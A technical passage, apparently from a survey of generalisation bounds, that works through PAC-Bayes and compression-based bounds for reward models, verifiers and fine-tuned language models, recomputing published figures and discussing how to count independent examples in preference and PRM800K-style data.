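Developers can further reduce the number of nats needed to name the changed weights by deciding in advance which weights training may change. Suppose they allow changes only in the final layer, which produces the score and has 4,096 weights. Naming 100 of these takes about 470 nats instead of 1,900, and the bound falls from 0.122 to just under 0.10. If all 4,096 changed, none would need to be named, but their 16-bit values would take 45,400 nats and the bound would be 0.48. Storing each value in fewer bits would reduce the total in both cases.

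The timing of pruning also matters. If developers prune the pretrained model before they see the preference data, the pruned model becomes the known starting point and its zeros add nothing to the bound. If they use the preference data to decide what to prune, every weight they set to zero counts as a changed weight.

In either case, developers must measure the training error on the exact model that the KL term describes. Sakamoto and Sato show how much pruning can change this error. At 90% sparsity, training accuracy fell by 19.8 points when they removed the weights closest to zero. After they reset and retrained the remaining weights, it was 0.3 points below its original level. When they removed randomly chosen weights instead, the drop was 88.8 points before retraining and 5.7 points after. The KL term falls by the same amount whichever weights developers remove, so they can judge their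 choice only by the training error.

Suppose a dense update to the example model misorders 5% of the pairs, and reducing it to 100 changed weights raises the error to 9%. The bound for the sparse version is then 0.176. Combining the dense version's error with the sparse version's KL term would give 0.122, which is not a valid bound for either model. With other forms of compression, too, the bound applies only to the compressed network, as Muthukumar and Sulam note about an earlier bound by Arora and colleagues.

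### Sparse activations

Muthukumar and Sulam's bound relies on inactive hidden units, so it doesn't require any weights to be zero. It applies to networks with ReLU units, which are inactive (output zero) when their input is negative. Units that stay inactive when the weights change slightly make the network less sensitive to noise than its size suggests.

The bound is the sum of three terms: the share of training examples that the network fails to classify by a required margin, a penalty for examples on which too few units stay safely inactive, and a term containing an ordinary Gaussian KL divergence. The penalty is the share of examples with too few safely inactive units, multiplied by twice the number of hidden layers. With two hidden layers, 1% of the examples would add four percentage points to the bound.

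The prior does not have to specify which units are inactive, so the bound has no term for identifying them. Sparsity lowers the KL term by allowing more noise. The permitted noise variance is roughly inversely proportional to an "effective width", which depends on how many units can be active. Halving the effective width nearly halves the KL term.

In experiments on handwritten digits, this produced bounds below 1 only for networks 100 units wide, and only with a prior centred on a network trained on 5% of the data. With a prior centred on zero, the bounds were close to 1. Wider networks had a smaller share of active connections, and Muthukumar and Sulam think this is why the bounds did not grow sharply with size. The result does not carry over directly to the process reward models that Song and colleagues examined, because those models are derived from language models with smooth activation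 functions, whose outputs are almost never exactly zero.

### Oracle inequalities and convergence rates

Statisticians have also studied how quickly a sparse network's error falls as the amount of data grows. Their results often involve the same spike-and-slab priors, but do not give a number that developers could compute for a trained model.

Steffen and Trabs prove an oracle inequality for networks that predict a numerical value. They draw a network from a posterior that favours low training error. With probability at least 1 − δ, for large enough n, its excess error (its squared error beyond that of the best possible predictor) is at most the minimum, over all sets I of positions, of

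4·(excess error of the best network with non-zero weights only in I) + (Ξ/n)·(|I|·L·ln(max(p, n)) + ln(2/δ)).

Here |I| is the number of positions in the set, L is the number of hidden layers, p is the number of inputs and Ξ is a constant. The "oracle" is the best network for each set. Finding it would require knowing the population distribution, and Steffen and Trabs call it "not accessible to the practitioner". Their theorem gives no numerical value for Ξ, and the inequality does not include the training error of the actual network.

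The inequality still shows when sparsity should help. If some network with few non-zero weights predicts well, the method will do nearly as well, even when the weights that matter are not known in advance. The second term grows with the number of non-zero weights divided by n, much like the complexity term in a PAC-Bayes bound. If every good network is dense, the minimum is large and the inequality gives only a weak guarantee.

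Sun and colleagues prove that their method can recover a suitable sparse network with up to the order of n/ln n connections, where n is the number of examples. For 100,000 examples, this expression is about 8,700, but the theorem does not fix the constant that multiplies it. *Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2025) specifies the prior's depth, width and number of non-zero weights by their rates of growth with n, which do not determine a single network size for a particular dataset.

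Bai, Song and Cheng (2019) write in *Adaptive Variational Bayesian Inference for Sparse Deep Neural Network* that, to their knowledge, methods that train a dense network and then prune it have no theoretical justification, by which they mean convergence guarantees of this kind. A PAC-Bayes bound does not need such a guarantee, because it holds for every posterior, whatever pruning rule produced it.

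Better algorithms for sampling sparse networks do not by themselves produce a bound either. In *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes*, Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues (2026) sample from a spike-and-slab posterior, setting weights to exactly zero during sampling. They found that the resulting networks can be more robust to noisy inputs than dense ones. But the KL term for such a posterior depends on its normalising constant, which is an average over every network under the prior. The samples do not directly give this constant.

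## Bounds from compressed models

Listing the non-zero weights of a sparse network is one way to describe a model in few bits. Other forms of compression work too, as long as a program fixed in advance can rebuild the exact model from the compressed file. A shorter file gives a smaller KL term.

### A prior based on description length

The Kolmogorov complexity K(h) of a model h is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it, in some fixed programming language. The definition allows only programs that mark their own end, so the sum of 2^−K(h) over all models is at most 1. Lotfi et al. and Zhu et al. both use the Solomonoff prior, which gives h a probability P(h) proportional to 2^−K(h). If the posterior puts all its probability on h, the KL term is ln(1/P(h)), which is at most K(h)·ln 2 nats.

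No algorithm can compute K(h) in general, but a bound needs only an upper limit on it, and any compressed file provides one. Suppose the file is C bits long. An arbitrary file does not mark its own end, so the decoder also needs its length, which a simple code can state in about 2 log₂ C bits. Converting to nats gives

ln(1/P(h)) ≤ C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

The formula leaves out a constant for the length of the decoding program. Developers can avoid both the constant and Kolmogorov complexity by giving every file of C bits the probability 6/(π²C²2^C). There are 2^C files of length C, so these probabilities add up to 1, and the KL term is half a nat more than the formula. For a file of 1,000 bytes, C ln 2 is 5,545 nats and 2 ln C is 18, so nearly all of the KL term comes from the length of the file.

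The guarantee then follows from the union bound. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do machine-learning research, states the simplest case, where a model depends on the data only through a message from a finite set fixed in advance. There can then be no more models than messages. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) starts from a more general theorem by Blum and Langford, which allows any prior that assigns descriptions probabilities summing to at most 1.

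Developers have to fix the decoder before they see the data. Otherwise they could write a decoder that already contained the trained weights, and the description length would be zero.

### What counts towards the description length

When developers fine-tune a pretrained model, the decoder can contain anything that does not depend on the fine-tuning data, and the file must supply everything else the decoder needs. Zhu and colleagues' accounting illustrates this division.

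| Needed to rebuild the model | Counts towards C? |
|---|---|
| Pretrained weights, and anything computed from them | No |
| Random matrices generated from a seed fixed in advance | No |
| Which layers to update, and how many numbers to train in each | No, if fixed in advance |
| The trained numbers, after rounding | Yes |
| The codebook (the values they are rounded to) | Yes, 16 bits per value |
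| The size of the codebook, if chosen after training | Yes, 4 bits for a choice among ten |

A seed adds no bits to the model's compressed size only if the developers never choose it by its results. If they try 1,000 seeds and keep the best, they have to add 10 bits to identify it. The learning rate can be left out of the count even if they tune it on the training data, because the decoder does not need it, but Lotfi and colleagues include it.

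### From small language models to LLaMA2-70B

Lotfi and colleagues' method, SubLoRA, trains a language model from random starting weights. A fixed random matrix expands a short trained vector into the entries of LoRA matrices, which are added to the starting weights. Only the short vector counts towards C, because a seed reproduces the random matrix and the starting weights. SubLoRA gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, but the compressed models often wrote ungrammatical text.

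In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) treated tokens rather than documents as data points, using a martingale argument instead of assuming independence. The much larger sample let them bound the error of ordinary pretrained models rounded to two bits per weight. On a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, they bounded the next-token error at 47.5% for LLaMA2-7B and 58.3% for LLaMA2-70B. The guarantee covers newly sampled next tokens in contexts from the dataset, but not new contexts.

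These bounds count every weight. At two bits each, 70 billion weights add about 20 percentage points to the bound and seven billion add about 6, which explains why the larger model has the worse guarantee. At the same two bits per weight, a seven-billion-weight reward model would need about 485 billion independent preference pairs to bring the penalty down to 0.1. For preference datasets of realistic size, a non-vacuous bound can therefore count only the weight update.

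### A bound for policies trained against an exact checker

In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues published bounds of this kind for fine-tuned language models. Their bounds apply to how often a policy succeeds according to an exact checker, such as a set of unit tests, not to how often a learned verifier is wrong. The same method can also be used for reward models and verifiers, and it shows how small a useful update can be.

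Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights, was fine-tuned on four tasks: mathematics, programming, general knowledge and Text-to-SQL (turning questions into database queries). A program checked each answer and supplied the reward.

A policy samples its answers, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The distribution of this randomness depends on the model, which complicates a union bound over models. Zhu and colleagues separate the two with the Gumbel-max trick. At each step, the model gives every token v a score ℓ_v, called a logit. The sampler draws independent noise ξ_v for every token from a Gumbel distribution and picks the token with the largest value of

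ℓ_v/τ + ξ_v,

where τ is the sampling temperature. This selects each token with exactly the probability that ordinary sampling would. The noise does not depend on the model, so the whole answer is a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model. The same is true of the Text-to-SQL task, where the policy can query a database for up to five turns, because the database always gives the same reply to the same query.

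With m training prompts and n sampled answers to each, their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy satisfies

true accuracy ≥ observed accuracy − (1 + 1/√n)·√[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ))/(2m)].

The 1/√n term accounts for the error in estimating the accuracy on each prompt from n samples, but it is unnecessary. The average result over the n answers to one prompt lies between 0 and 1. These averages are independent across prompts, and their expected value is the policy's true accuracy, so applying Hoeffding's inequality to them directly gives the same bound without the 1/√n term.

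### Compressing the policy into a kilobyte

Standard fine-tuning produces updates that are far too large to give a small penalty. According to Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a summary by one of the groups behind the work, even the smallest LoRA update to a four-billion-weight model is more than 500 times too large for a penalty of around 0.1 with 500,000 prompts.

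Zhu and colleagues therefore used TinyLoRA, introduced by Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. It starts from the singular value decomposition of a pretrained weight matrix, which breaks the matrix into directions ordered by importance. TinyLoRA keeps the r most important directions and changes the matrix by

ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

The matrices U, Σ and V come from the pretrained weights, and the small matrices P₁ to P_u are random and fixed. Training changes only the u numbers v₁ to v_u. Zhu and colleagues set u = 16 for each of 249 weight matrices, which gives 3,984 trained numbers.

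Training so few numbers directly from the checker's rewards did not work well, so Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher with an ordinary rank-64 LoRA update, then trained the TinyLoRA student to imitate it. The student wrote its own answers, and training reduced the divergence between its predictions and the teacher's at every token. This gives feedback on each token, whereas the checker gives one result per answer. The bound depends only on the final student, so the teacher's size does not affect it. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, and their updates were on average 14,796 times more compressible.

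The last step was to round every trained number to one of five values and compress the resulting list with the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, which predicts each entry from the ones before it. If value j has appeared n_j times among the first i entries, the code gives it probability (n_j + ½)/(i + 5/2) of appearing next. Common values then take fewer bits, and the file does not need to list their frequencies. For programming and general knowledge, more than 80% of the numbers were rounded to a single value near zero, so the code needed less than one bit per number, and it did not have to list the positions of the others.

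For mathematics, the list takes 7,642 bits, the five codebook values 80 bits and the choice of codebook size 4 bits. The total is 7,726 bits, or 966 bytes.

### Recomputing the bounds

The mathematics dataset has 456,285 prompts. With δ = 0.05, the description contributes 5,355 nats, its length adds 18 and the confidence level adds 4, for a total of 5,377. The penalty for fitting the prompts is then √(5,377/(2 × 456,285)), or 0.077. With 64 answers per prompt, the theorem multiplies this by 1.125, which adds 0.010. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on only 4,096 of the training prompts to save computation, which adds another √(ln(3/δ)/(2 × 4,096)), or 0.022. The total penalty is 0.109.

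The same calculation for the other tasks gives the following figures, which may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Task | Prompts | Description (bits) | Fitting the prompts | Sampling answers | Evaluating 4,096 prompts | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 0.077 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.109 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 0.049 | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.077 |
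| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 0.054 | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.083 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 0.033 | 0.004 | 0.022 | 0.060 |

The totals agree with the reported gaps of 6 to 11 percentage points between the bounds and the students' accuracy. Without the compression code, at a plain three bits per number, the penalty would be much larger, at 0.130 for mathematics and 0.125 for programming.

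Several smaller figures are harder to reproduce. Zhu and colleagues put the penalty for fitting the prompts at 7–8% in every task except Text-to-SQL, but their description lengths give a penalty in that range only for mathematics. The Bridgewater AIA Labs summary gives the number of evaluated prompts as 14,096 instead of 4,096, which would lower the mathematics total to 0.098. The allowance of 0.022 assumes that the evaluated prompts were not used to choose the student. If the researchers used them to compare the ten codebook sizes, the allowance should be 0.028.

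Zhu and colleagues also bound the original Text-to-SQL reward, which runs from −1 for a malformed query to 1 for a correct one. They report a lower bound of 0.56 for a student with an average reward of 0.64. Doubling the reward's range doubles the penalty to 0.119, so the bound should be about 0.52. The published value matches a calculation that omits the allowance for evaluating only 4,096 prompts.

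### Ablations and limits

Removing the teacher and training the TinyLoRA student directly on rewards lowered the bounds by 15% on average. Replacing TinyLoRA with the smallest ordinary LoRA update made the bounds vacuous for every codebook size, and using ordinary LoRA on a smaller base model with two billion weights did not help. According to Bridgewater AIA Labs, every variant collapsed with a two-value codebook, while with larger codebooks the description grew faster than the accuracy improved.

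Zhu and colleagues note that the guarantee covers only prompts from the training distribution, and that nobody has shown that models much larger than four billion weights can be compressed this far without losing accuracy. When they tested each student on the other three tasks, 9 of the 12 lower bounds were above the base model's accuracy. The mathematics student gained 25.9 points on general knowledge, while the Text-to-SQL student was 4 points below the base model on mathematics. These figures come from fresh labelled data in the new domain, so they include no penalty for description length.

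Contamination could also invalidate the proof. The datasets were public before Qwen3.5-4B appeared in February 2026, so its pretraining data may have included them. Morris and colleagues suggest that earlier Qwen models may have seen examples similar to the mathematics problems in their study, which would help explain why tiny updates worked so well.

### The bit budget of a reward model

A reward model that outputs a single score always gives the same score to the same answer, so its bound needs no allowance for sampling. For n independent pairs, the penalty is

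√[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ))/(2n)].

The layer that produces the score is usually new, so the pretrained weights do not determine it, and all 4,096 of its weights count towards C. Developers can avoid this by using the language model's existing output layer, for example by taking the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" as the score.

A verifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict usually samples that reasoning, so its verdict can vary between runs. Zhu and colleagues' theorem, with its allowance for sampling, covers this case and bounds the average error of a single verdict. The allowance is unnecessary if the verifier always picks the most likely token. If developers take a majority vote over 64 verdicts, the loss has to be the error of the vote, and the 64 sets of sampling noise must be treated as part of one example.

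Solving the formula for C gives the largest description that a chosen penalty allows. A penalty of 0.1 limits the numerator to 0.02n nats, which is 2,000 nats for 100,000 pairs. Subtracting 3 for the confidence level (δ = 0.05) and 16 for the length of the file leaves 1,981 nats, or about 2,860 bits.

The last column of the table uses the small-kl form for a model with 5% training error and a target bound of 15%. It allows about two and a half times as many bits.

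| Independent examples | Bits allowed for a penalty of 0.1 | Bits allowed by the small-kl form at 5% training error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (the size of MultiPref) | 270 | 710 |
| 100,000 (the running example) | 2,860 | 7,290 |
| 300,000 (the size of BeaverTails) | 8,600 | 21,900 |
| 800,000 (the number of step labels in PRM800K) | 23,000 | 58,500 |
| 10 million | 288,000 | 732,000 |

The PRM800K row is optimistic, because steps of the same solution are not independent.

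Ordinary LoRA updates do not fit any of these budgets. The smallest one for Llama 3 8B trains three million parameters, according to Morris and colleagues. Even at 2.3 bits per parameter, keeping the penalty to 0.1 would require about 240 million pairs. An update of 3,426 bits, the size of Zhu and colleagues' programming student, would nearly fit the 100,000-pair budget. If the example reward model still misordered 5% of its pairs with an update of that size, the small-kl bound would be 11.2%.

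Experiments are needed to show whether a reward model can learn enough from such a small update. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train only 13 parameters (26 bytes) of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 parameters on worked solutions reached only 83%. The size of the gain depends on the evaluation, though. In another of their experiments, the model scored 88.2% before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters. All the tests were in mathematics, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance.

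Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution contains many irrelevant details, with nothing to separate them from the ones that matter. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer, and that bit is only about whether the answer succeeded. Reward models also learn from labels, but each label on a pair carries at most one bit, so on this argument they should need small updates too. Morris and colleagues did not train any reward models. The closest evidence comes from Lamb and colleagues' safety judges, which were less accurate with the most compact updates than with ordinary LoRA.

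### Judges defined by a prompt

Developers can also turn a language model into a judge by writing a prompt, without changing any weights, so the prompt is the whole description of the judge. If every token in a vocabulary of 150,000 is equally likely under the prior, a 50-token prompt has a KL term of 596 nats. With 1,000 labelled pairs, this gives a penalty of about 0.55.

*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) uses a language model as the prior instead, which gives natural-sounding prompts a smaller KL term. At an average of 3 nats per token, the same 50-token prompt would have a KL term of 150 nats and a penalty of about 0.28. The paper reports tight bounds for prompts that tell an image classifier what each class is, even on the large ImageNet dataset. The bounds apply directly to the one prompt in use because the set of possible prompts is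 discrete. They can still be vacuous when there are few labelled examples, so *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) looks for more informative priors.

### Are verifiers simpler than generators?

Checking an answer often seems easier than producing one. If a reward model is a simpler function than the policy it trains, it might have a shorter description and therefore a tighter bound.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) makes the case for simpler reward models. Developers can train a policy directly on preference pairs, or train a reward model on the pairs first and use its scores to train the policy. The second method cannot add information about people's preferences, yet it works better. On a summarisation task, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained directly on the pairs for two passes won 52.2% of comparisons with human-written summaries. Replacing the second pass with training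 on a reward model's scores raised the win rate to 59.3%.

The paper attributes the advantage to simple reward models being learnable from fewer examples. Training on such a model's scores then limits the search to policies that are optimal for simple reward models. If this is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as writing, and two experiments support this. With two-word summaries, the reward model improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. It gave no improvement when the reward was word overlap with a reference summary, which a reward model could compute exactly only by storing all the references.

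The paper also found that reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries nearly as well as reward models of the policy's size. But the number of weights is little guide to description length. Small and large reward models both start from pretrained weights, and a bound counts only the changes to those weights, so a small model could still need an update that takes a long description.

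The theoretical evidence is mixed as well. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) shows that verifying steps is no easier than generating them when each problem has only one accepted proof and there are few possible next steps, because an efficient algorithm for either task yields one for the other. For verifiers that judge only complete proofs, the paper constructs problems where checking is fast but no efficient method can generate all the proofs. Both results concern computing time, and a function that takes a long time to compute can still have a short description.

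Fine-tuned generators may also compress well, as in Morris and colleagues' 26-byte update. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained small LoRA updates to imitate a model after reinforcement learning, and concluded that the change reinforcement learning had made was low-dimensional. If pretraining has already taught a model most of what it needs, a short update may be enough for either role.

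None of these papers measures whether reward models need fewer bits than policies. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* leaves a more precise comparison of their complexity to future work. Lamb and colleagues' smallest judge update takes 80 bits and Zhu and colleagues' policy updates take 3,426 to 7,987 bits, but the base models, tasks and losses of accuracy all differ. A direct test would train a reward model and a policy from the same base model on the same pairs, then compress both updates until each had lost, say, 5% of its gain from training.

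## What counts as an independent example

In a generalisation bound, n is the number of independent examples, which in reward data is usually far smaller than the number of labels. The proof assumes independence, so a bound computed with too large an n is unproven even if its formula is correct.

Preference datasets often contain several pairs built from one prompt. InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, with 6 to 36 pairs each, gave between 198,000 and 1.2 million pairs but at most 33,000 independent examples. PRM data have more layers, because each problem has several solutions and each solution has several steps. A PRM reads a step together with everything before it, so the input for step 6 contains the whole input for step 5. The labels overlap too. For most of PRM800K, labellers stopped at the first incorrect step. A ten-step solution then has only 11 possible labellings (a first error at one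 of the ten steps, or none), so its labels carry at most 3.5 bits, compared with up to ten bits for ten independent binary labels.

Automatic labelling can produce many step labels from each question, but only the questions count as independent examples in a bound for new questions. The dataset in *VisualPRM* (2025), a verifier for questions about images, has four solutions per question, up to 12 steps per solution and 16 sampled continuations per step. Its 2 million labelled steps come from about 400,000 solutions, and so from roughly 100,000 questions. The continuations make the labels less noisy but add no examples. The same limit applies to labelling by tree search, which *MM-PRM* (2025) praises for producing many step labels from limited seed data.

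### PRM800K at three levels

Suppose a PRM trained on PRM800K has a KL term of 2,000 nats and a training error of 5%, however the developers average that error. With δ = 0.05, the bounds are as follows.

| Unit counted | n | Square-root bound | Small-kl bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels | 800,000 | 0.085 | 0.067 |
| Solutions | 75,000 | 0.166 | 0.117 |
| Problems | 12,000 | 0.339 | 0.271 |

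Counting steps instead of problems makes the small-kl bound look four times better. Lightman and colleagues report that 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, so a PRM that always answered "correct" would be wrong on about 27% of steps. The bound that counts problems is no better than that 27% error rate.

The bit budget for a 15% bound also shrinks, from 58,500 bits to about 850. Lamb and colleagues' 80-bit update would fit within it, but none of Zhu and colleagues' updates would.

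More labels on the same problems would not raise n. Because Lightman and colleagues were labelling several solutions to each problem, they risked overfitting to the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. To avoid this, they moved 4,500 of the test problems into the training set. Their dataset, PRM800K, therefore already covers all of MATH except the 500 problems they kept for testing.

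The effective sample size usually lies between the number of problems and the number of labels. If N labels come in groups of m, and the errors within a group have correlation ρ, the average error varies as much as it would with N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent labels. PRM800K has about 67 labels per problem, so a correlation of 0.1 would reduce its 800,000 labels to an effective sample size of about 106,000. But the correlation differs from model to model, and the bound has to hold for all of them. A model that gets either every step of a problem right or every step wrong has a correlation of 1, which reduces the effective sample size to about 12,000, the number of problems.

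### Averaging within a prompt

The most direct remedy is to average the loss over all the pairs or steps that share a prompt and treat that average as one example. Each average lies between 0 and 1, and the averages for different prompts are independent if the prompts are, so the small-kl form applies with n equal to the number of prompts. The guarantee covers the average error on a new prompt, with every prompt weighted equally however many pairs it produced.

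*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes using the same averaging in training. Training on shuffled pairs caused the reward model to overfit, so the researchers put all the pairs from each prompt into a single batch element and divided their total loss by the number of pairs. This stopped the overfitting and greatly improved validation accuracy.

The theorem by Zhu and colleagues also counts prompts as the independent examples. The error from the choice of m prompts shrinks like 1/√m, and the error from sampling n answers to each prompt shrinks like 1/√(mn), so more answers per prompt reduce only the second error. Counting all 64 answers to each of their 456,285 mathematics prompts as independent examples would have reduced the penalty for fitting the prompts from 0.077 to 0.010.

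The prompts may still depend on each other. The Text-to-SQL set has 2,544,390 synthetic questions about 16,583 databases, or about 153 per database. If the questions were generated independently for a fixed set of databases, the published bound covers new questions about those databases. For a guarantee that covers new databases, we would have to count each database, rather than each question, as one independent example. That would raise the penalty for fitting the prompts from 0.033 to 0.41.

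Song and colleagues assume independent examples, but they describe PRM training data as n questions, each with a series of nested, labelled partial solutions. Partial solutions to the same question are dependent, so the assumption fails if n counts steps. In a note on limitations, they concede that the assumptions "may not fully hold" but maintain that the analysis remains valid. That claim is too strong, because their proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to n independent losses.

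The theorem is easy to repair by letting n be the number of questions and averaging the loss over each question's steps, but the bounds become looser. For Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, the sparsity formula gives a bound of 313 when n is PRM800K's 800,000 steps and about 2,550 when n is its 12,000 questions.

### A small pool of annotators

Averaging within prompts does not remove the dependence between labels from the same person. If developers assign each prompt at random to someone from a fixed pool, the examples are independent given that pool, and the bound covers new prompts judged by the same pool. A bound that covers new annotators must use the number of annotators as its sample size. InstructGPT had about 40 annotators, so even a model fixed in advance, which has no KL term, would have a penalty of √(ln(1/0.05)/80), or 19 percentage points.

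The actual loss of accuracy was much smaller. The InstructGPT researchers divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on the labellers used for training and 69.6% on the held-out labellers. This suggests the labellers had similar preferences, but 40 people are too few for a tight guarantee about people outside the pool.

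### Splitting a dependency graph

Some dependences do not form tidy groups. Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel (2009), in *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data*, represent them as a graph with one node per example and an edge between any two dependent examples. They colour the nodes so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour, which makes each colour a group of independent examples. The standard proof works within each group, and averaging over the groups gives

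kl(L̂(Q)‖L(Q)) ≤ (χ\*/m)·[KL(Q‖P) + ln((m + χ\*)/(δχ\*))].

The effective sample size is m/χ\*, where m is the number of examples and χ\* is the fractional chromatic number of the dependency graph, roughly the smallest number of colours needed so that no two dependent examples share a colour. χ\* is hard to compute exactly for large graphs, but it is at least the size of the largest set of mutually dependent examples and at most one more than the largest number of edges at any node.

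In PRM800K, all the labels on one problem depend on each other, so χ\* is at least the number of labels on the most heavily labelled problem. If every problem had 67 labels and there were no other dependences, the effective sample size would be about 12,000, the same as with averaging. A single problem with 1,000 labels would reduce the effective sample size of the whole dataset to 800. Averaging within problems avoids this, but it weights each problem equally, while the chromatic bound weights each step equally.

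The method is more useful when the same answers appear in many pairs. Suppose developers collect quality ratings for 1,000 independent answers and form all 499,500 possible pairs. Ralaivola and colleagues prove that these pairs count as 500 independent examples, because 1,000 answers can form at most 500 pairs without repeating an answer.

By the same reasoning, the 36 pairs from nine answers to one prompt can count as four examples, but only if the prompts are held fixed, because all 36 pairs share the same prompt. The bound then covers only new answers to the same prompts. Even then, the judgements might be dependent, because InstructGPT's labellers ranked all the answers to a prompt in one task.

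### Martingale bounds

Martingale bounds keep the larger count but certify a different error. Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues (2011), in *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales*, extended PAC-Bayes theory to sequences in which each example may depend on all the earlier ones. For a model h and examples Z₁, Z₂ and so on, define

X_t(h) = E[loss(h, Z_t) | Z₁, …, Z_{t−1}] − loss(h, Z_t).

Given everything before example t, the difference between the expected loss on that example and the loss that occurred always has an expected value of zero. *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2011) points out that the proof needs only this condition, not independence. Azuma's inequality replaces Hoeffding's lemma, and the square-root form of the bound holds with the full number of examples, apart from a small allowance for choosing λ.

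The bound limits the average conditional expected loss over the contexts that occurred. For PRM800K's steps in sequence, it would be about 8.5%, close to the first square-root figure in the table. But only 12,000 of the 800,000 terms, or 1.5%, involve a problem that has not appeared before. A verifier that had memorised the solution to every training problem could have a low average conditional error and still fail on new problems, because those failures would add at most 1.5 percentage points.

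Lotfi and colleagues accept a similar limit in their token-level bounds for language models, arguing that the next token is often very uncertain even in a familiar context. New solutions to a familiar problem also vary, but a developer who wants to use a verifier on new problems needs the bound that treats each problem as one example.

### Mixing times for trajectories

In reinforcement learning, an agent's states depend on each other along a trajectory, but the dependence may fade. The mixing time τ is the number of steps after which the distribution of the state is nearly the same wherever the trajectory started. Zitouni and colleagues use it in a bound for T trajectories of H steps each. With rewards between 0 and R_max, discounted by a factor γ per step, their penalty is

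R_max·√[τ·(1 − γ²ᴴ)/(1 − γ²)·(KL(Q‖P) + ln(√2/δ))/T].

The guarantee covers the expected return on a new trajectory. A longer mixing time τ loosens it, and underestimating τ can make it false. Zitouni and colleagues estimate τ from how quickly rewards and state features lose their correlation over time, and keep the largest estimate so far. This is cautious, but the confidence level 1 − δ does not account for the chance that the estimate is too low.

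Developers could avoid estimating τ by treating each trajectory as one example. With γ = 0.99 and long trajectories, the return lies between 0 and 100·R_max, so the ordinary square-root penalty is about 71·R_max·√(KL(Q‖P)/T), ignoring the confidence terms. The mixing-time penalty is about 7.1·R_max·√(τ·KL(Q‖P)/T), which is smaller only if τ is below about 100. Zitouni and colleagues tested values of τ up to 1,000, where the mixing-time penalty is about three times the ordinary one.

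Mixing-time corrections do not suit PRM data, because every step of a solution depends on the same problem and this dependence does not fade as the solution gets longer.

### Duplicates and near-duplicates

Synthetic preference sets often contain many variants of the same material. Suppose a language model had written the 100,000 prompts in the running example by paraphrasing each of 10,000 seed prompts ten times. With a KL term of 2,000 nats, the small-kl bound would rise from 10.6% to 30%, because only the seeds are independent. String matching would miss many of these variants, just as Lightman and colleagues note that it may miss rephrased test problems in pretraining data. It is safer to record which seed each prompt came from and average over each seed's variants.

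Even one copied pair raises χ\* from 1 to 2 in the chromatic bound, which halves the effective sample size and raises the bound in the example from 10.6% to 13.6%. Deleting the copy restores the original bound. Ralaivola and colleagues require developers to choose the deletions before computing the bound, or else to include a penalty for the choice. Choosing 1,000 of 100,000 pairs to delete afterwards would add a penalty of about 5,600 nats.

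Identical prompts can be independent examples. Two customers may independently ask the same question, and a random sample should then contain it twice. The InstructGPT researchers removed prompts that shared a long opening passage and allowed at most 200 prompts per customer. This keeps a few customers from dominating the data, but a bound computed on the filtered data applies only to the filtered distribution, in which common requests are rarer than in actual use.

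### Adaptive collection

Active learning can make examples dependent even when they come from different problems. Lightman and colleagues collected about 95% of PRM800K in ten rounds. In each round, they sampled solutions, ranked them with their current best PRM, and showed labellers the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers. They then retrained the PRM on all the latest labels. Only 13.2% of the solutions from these rounds ended in a correct answer, compared with 85.1% in the initial phase.

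From the second round on, the labels on each problem influenced which solutions labellers saw for every other problem. A dependency graph would therefore connect nearly all the later examples, and the effective sample size would be close to 1. This leaves the table's bound for 12,000 problems unproven for the real PRM800K.

Martingale bounds allow each example to depend on earlier ones, so they can be used with this kind of collection. They would certify the average error on the mixture of solutions that the successive PRMs selected, but not the error on solutions that a later PRM might select. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) lists several versions. Some account for how much the losses vary, and others hold at every sample size at once, so developers can decide during collection when to stop.

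Developers can also keep problems independent by training a selector on separate problems and then freezing it. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues used a fixed selector, but they had trained it on one solution to each of the same problems. They estimated that active learning was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection. Retraining the selector during collection gave no further improvement in a preliminary test, so freezing it may have little downside.

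The frozen selector should pick a fixed number of solutions per problem. If it picked the highest-scoring solutions across the whole dataset, the selection for one problem would depend on the scores for the others, making the problems dependent again. With a fixed number per problem, the developers could average within each problem and use the ordinary bound. This bound would cover the convincing wrong answers that the selector prefers, so they would need a second, randomly chosen sample to bound the error on ordinary solutions.

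## Bounds published for reward and verifier models

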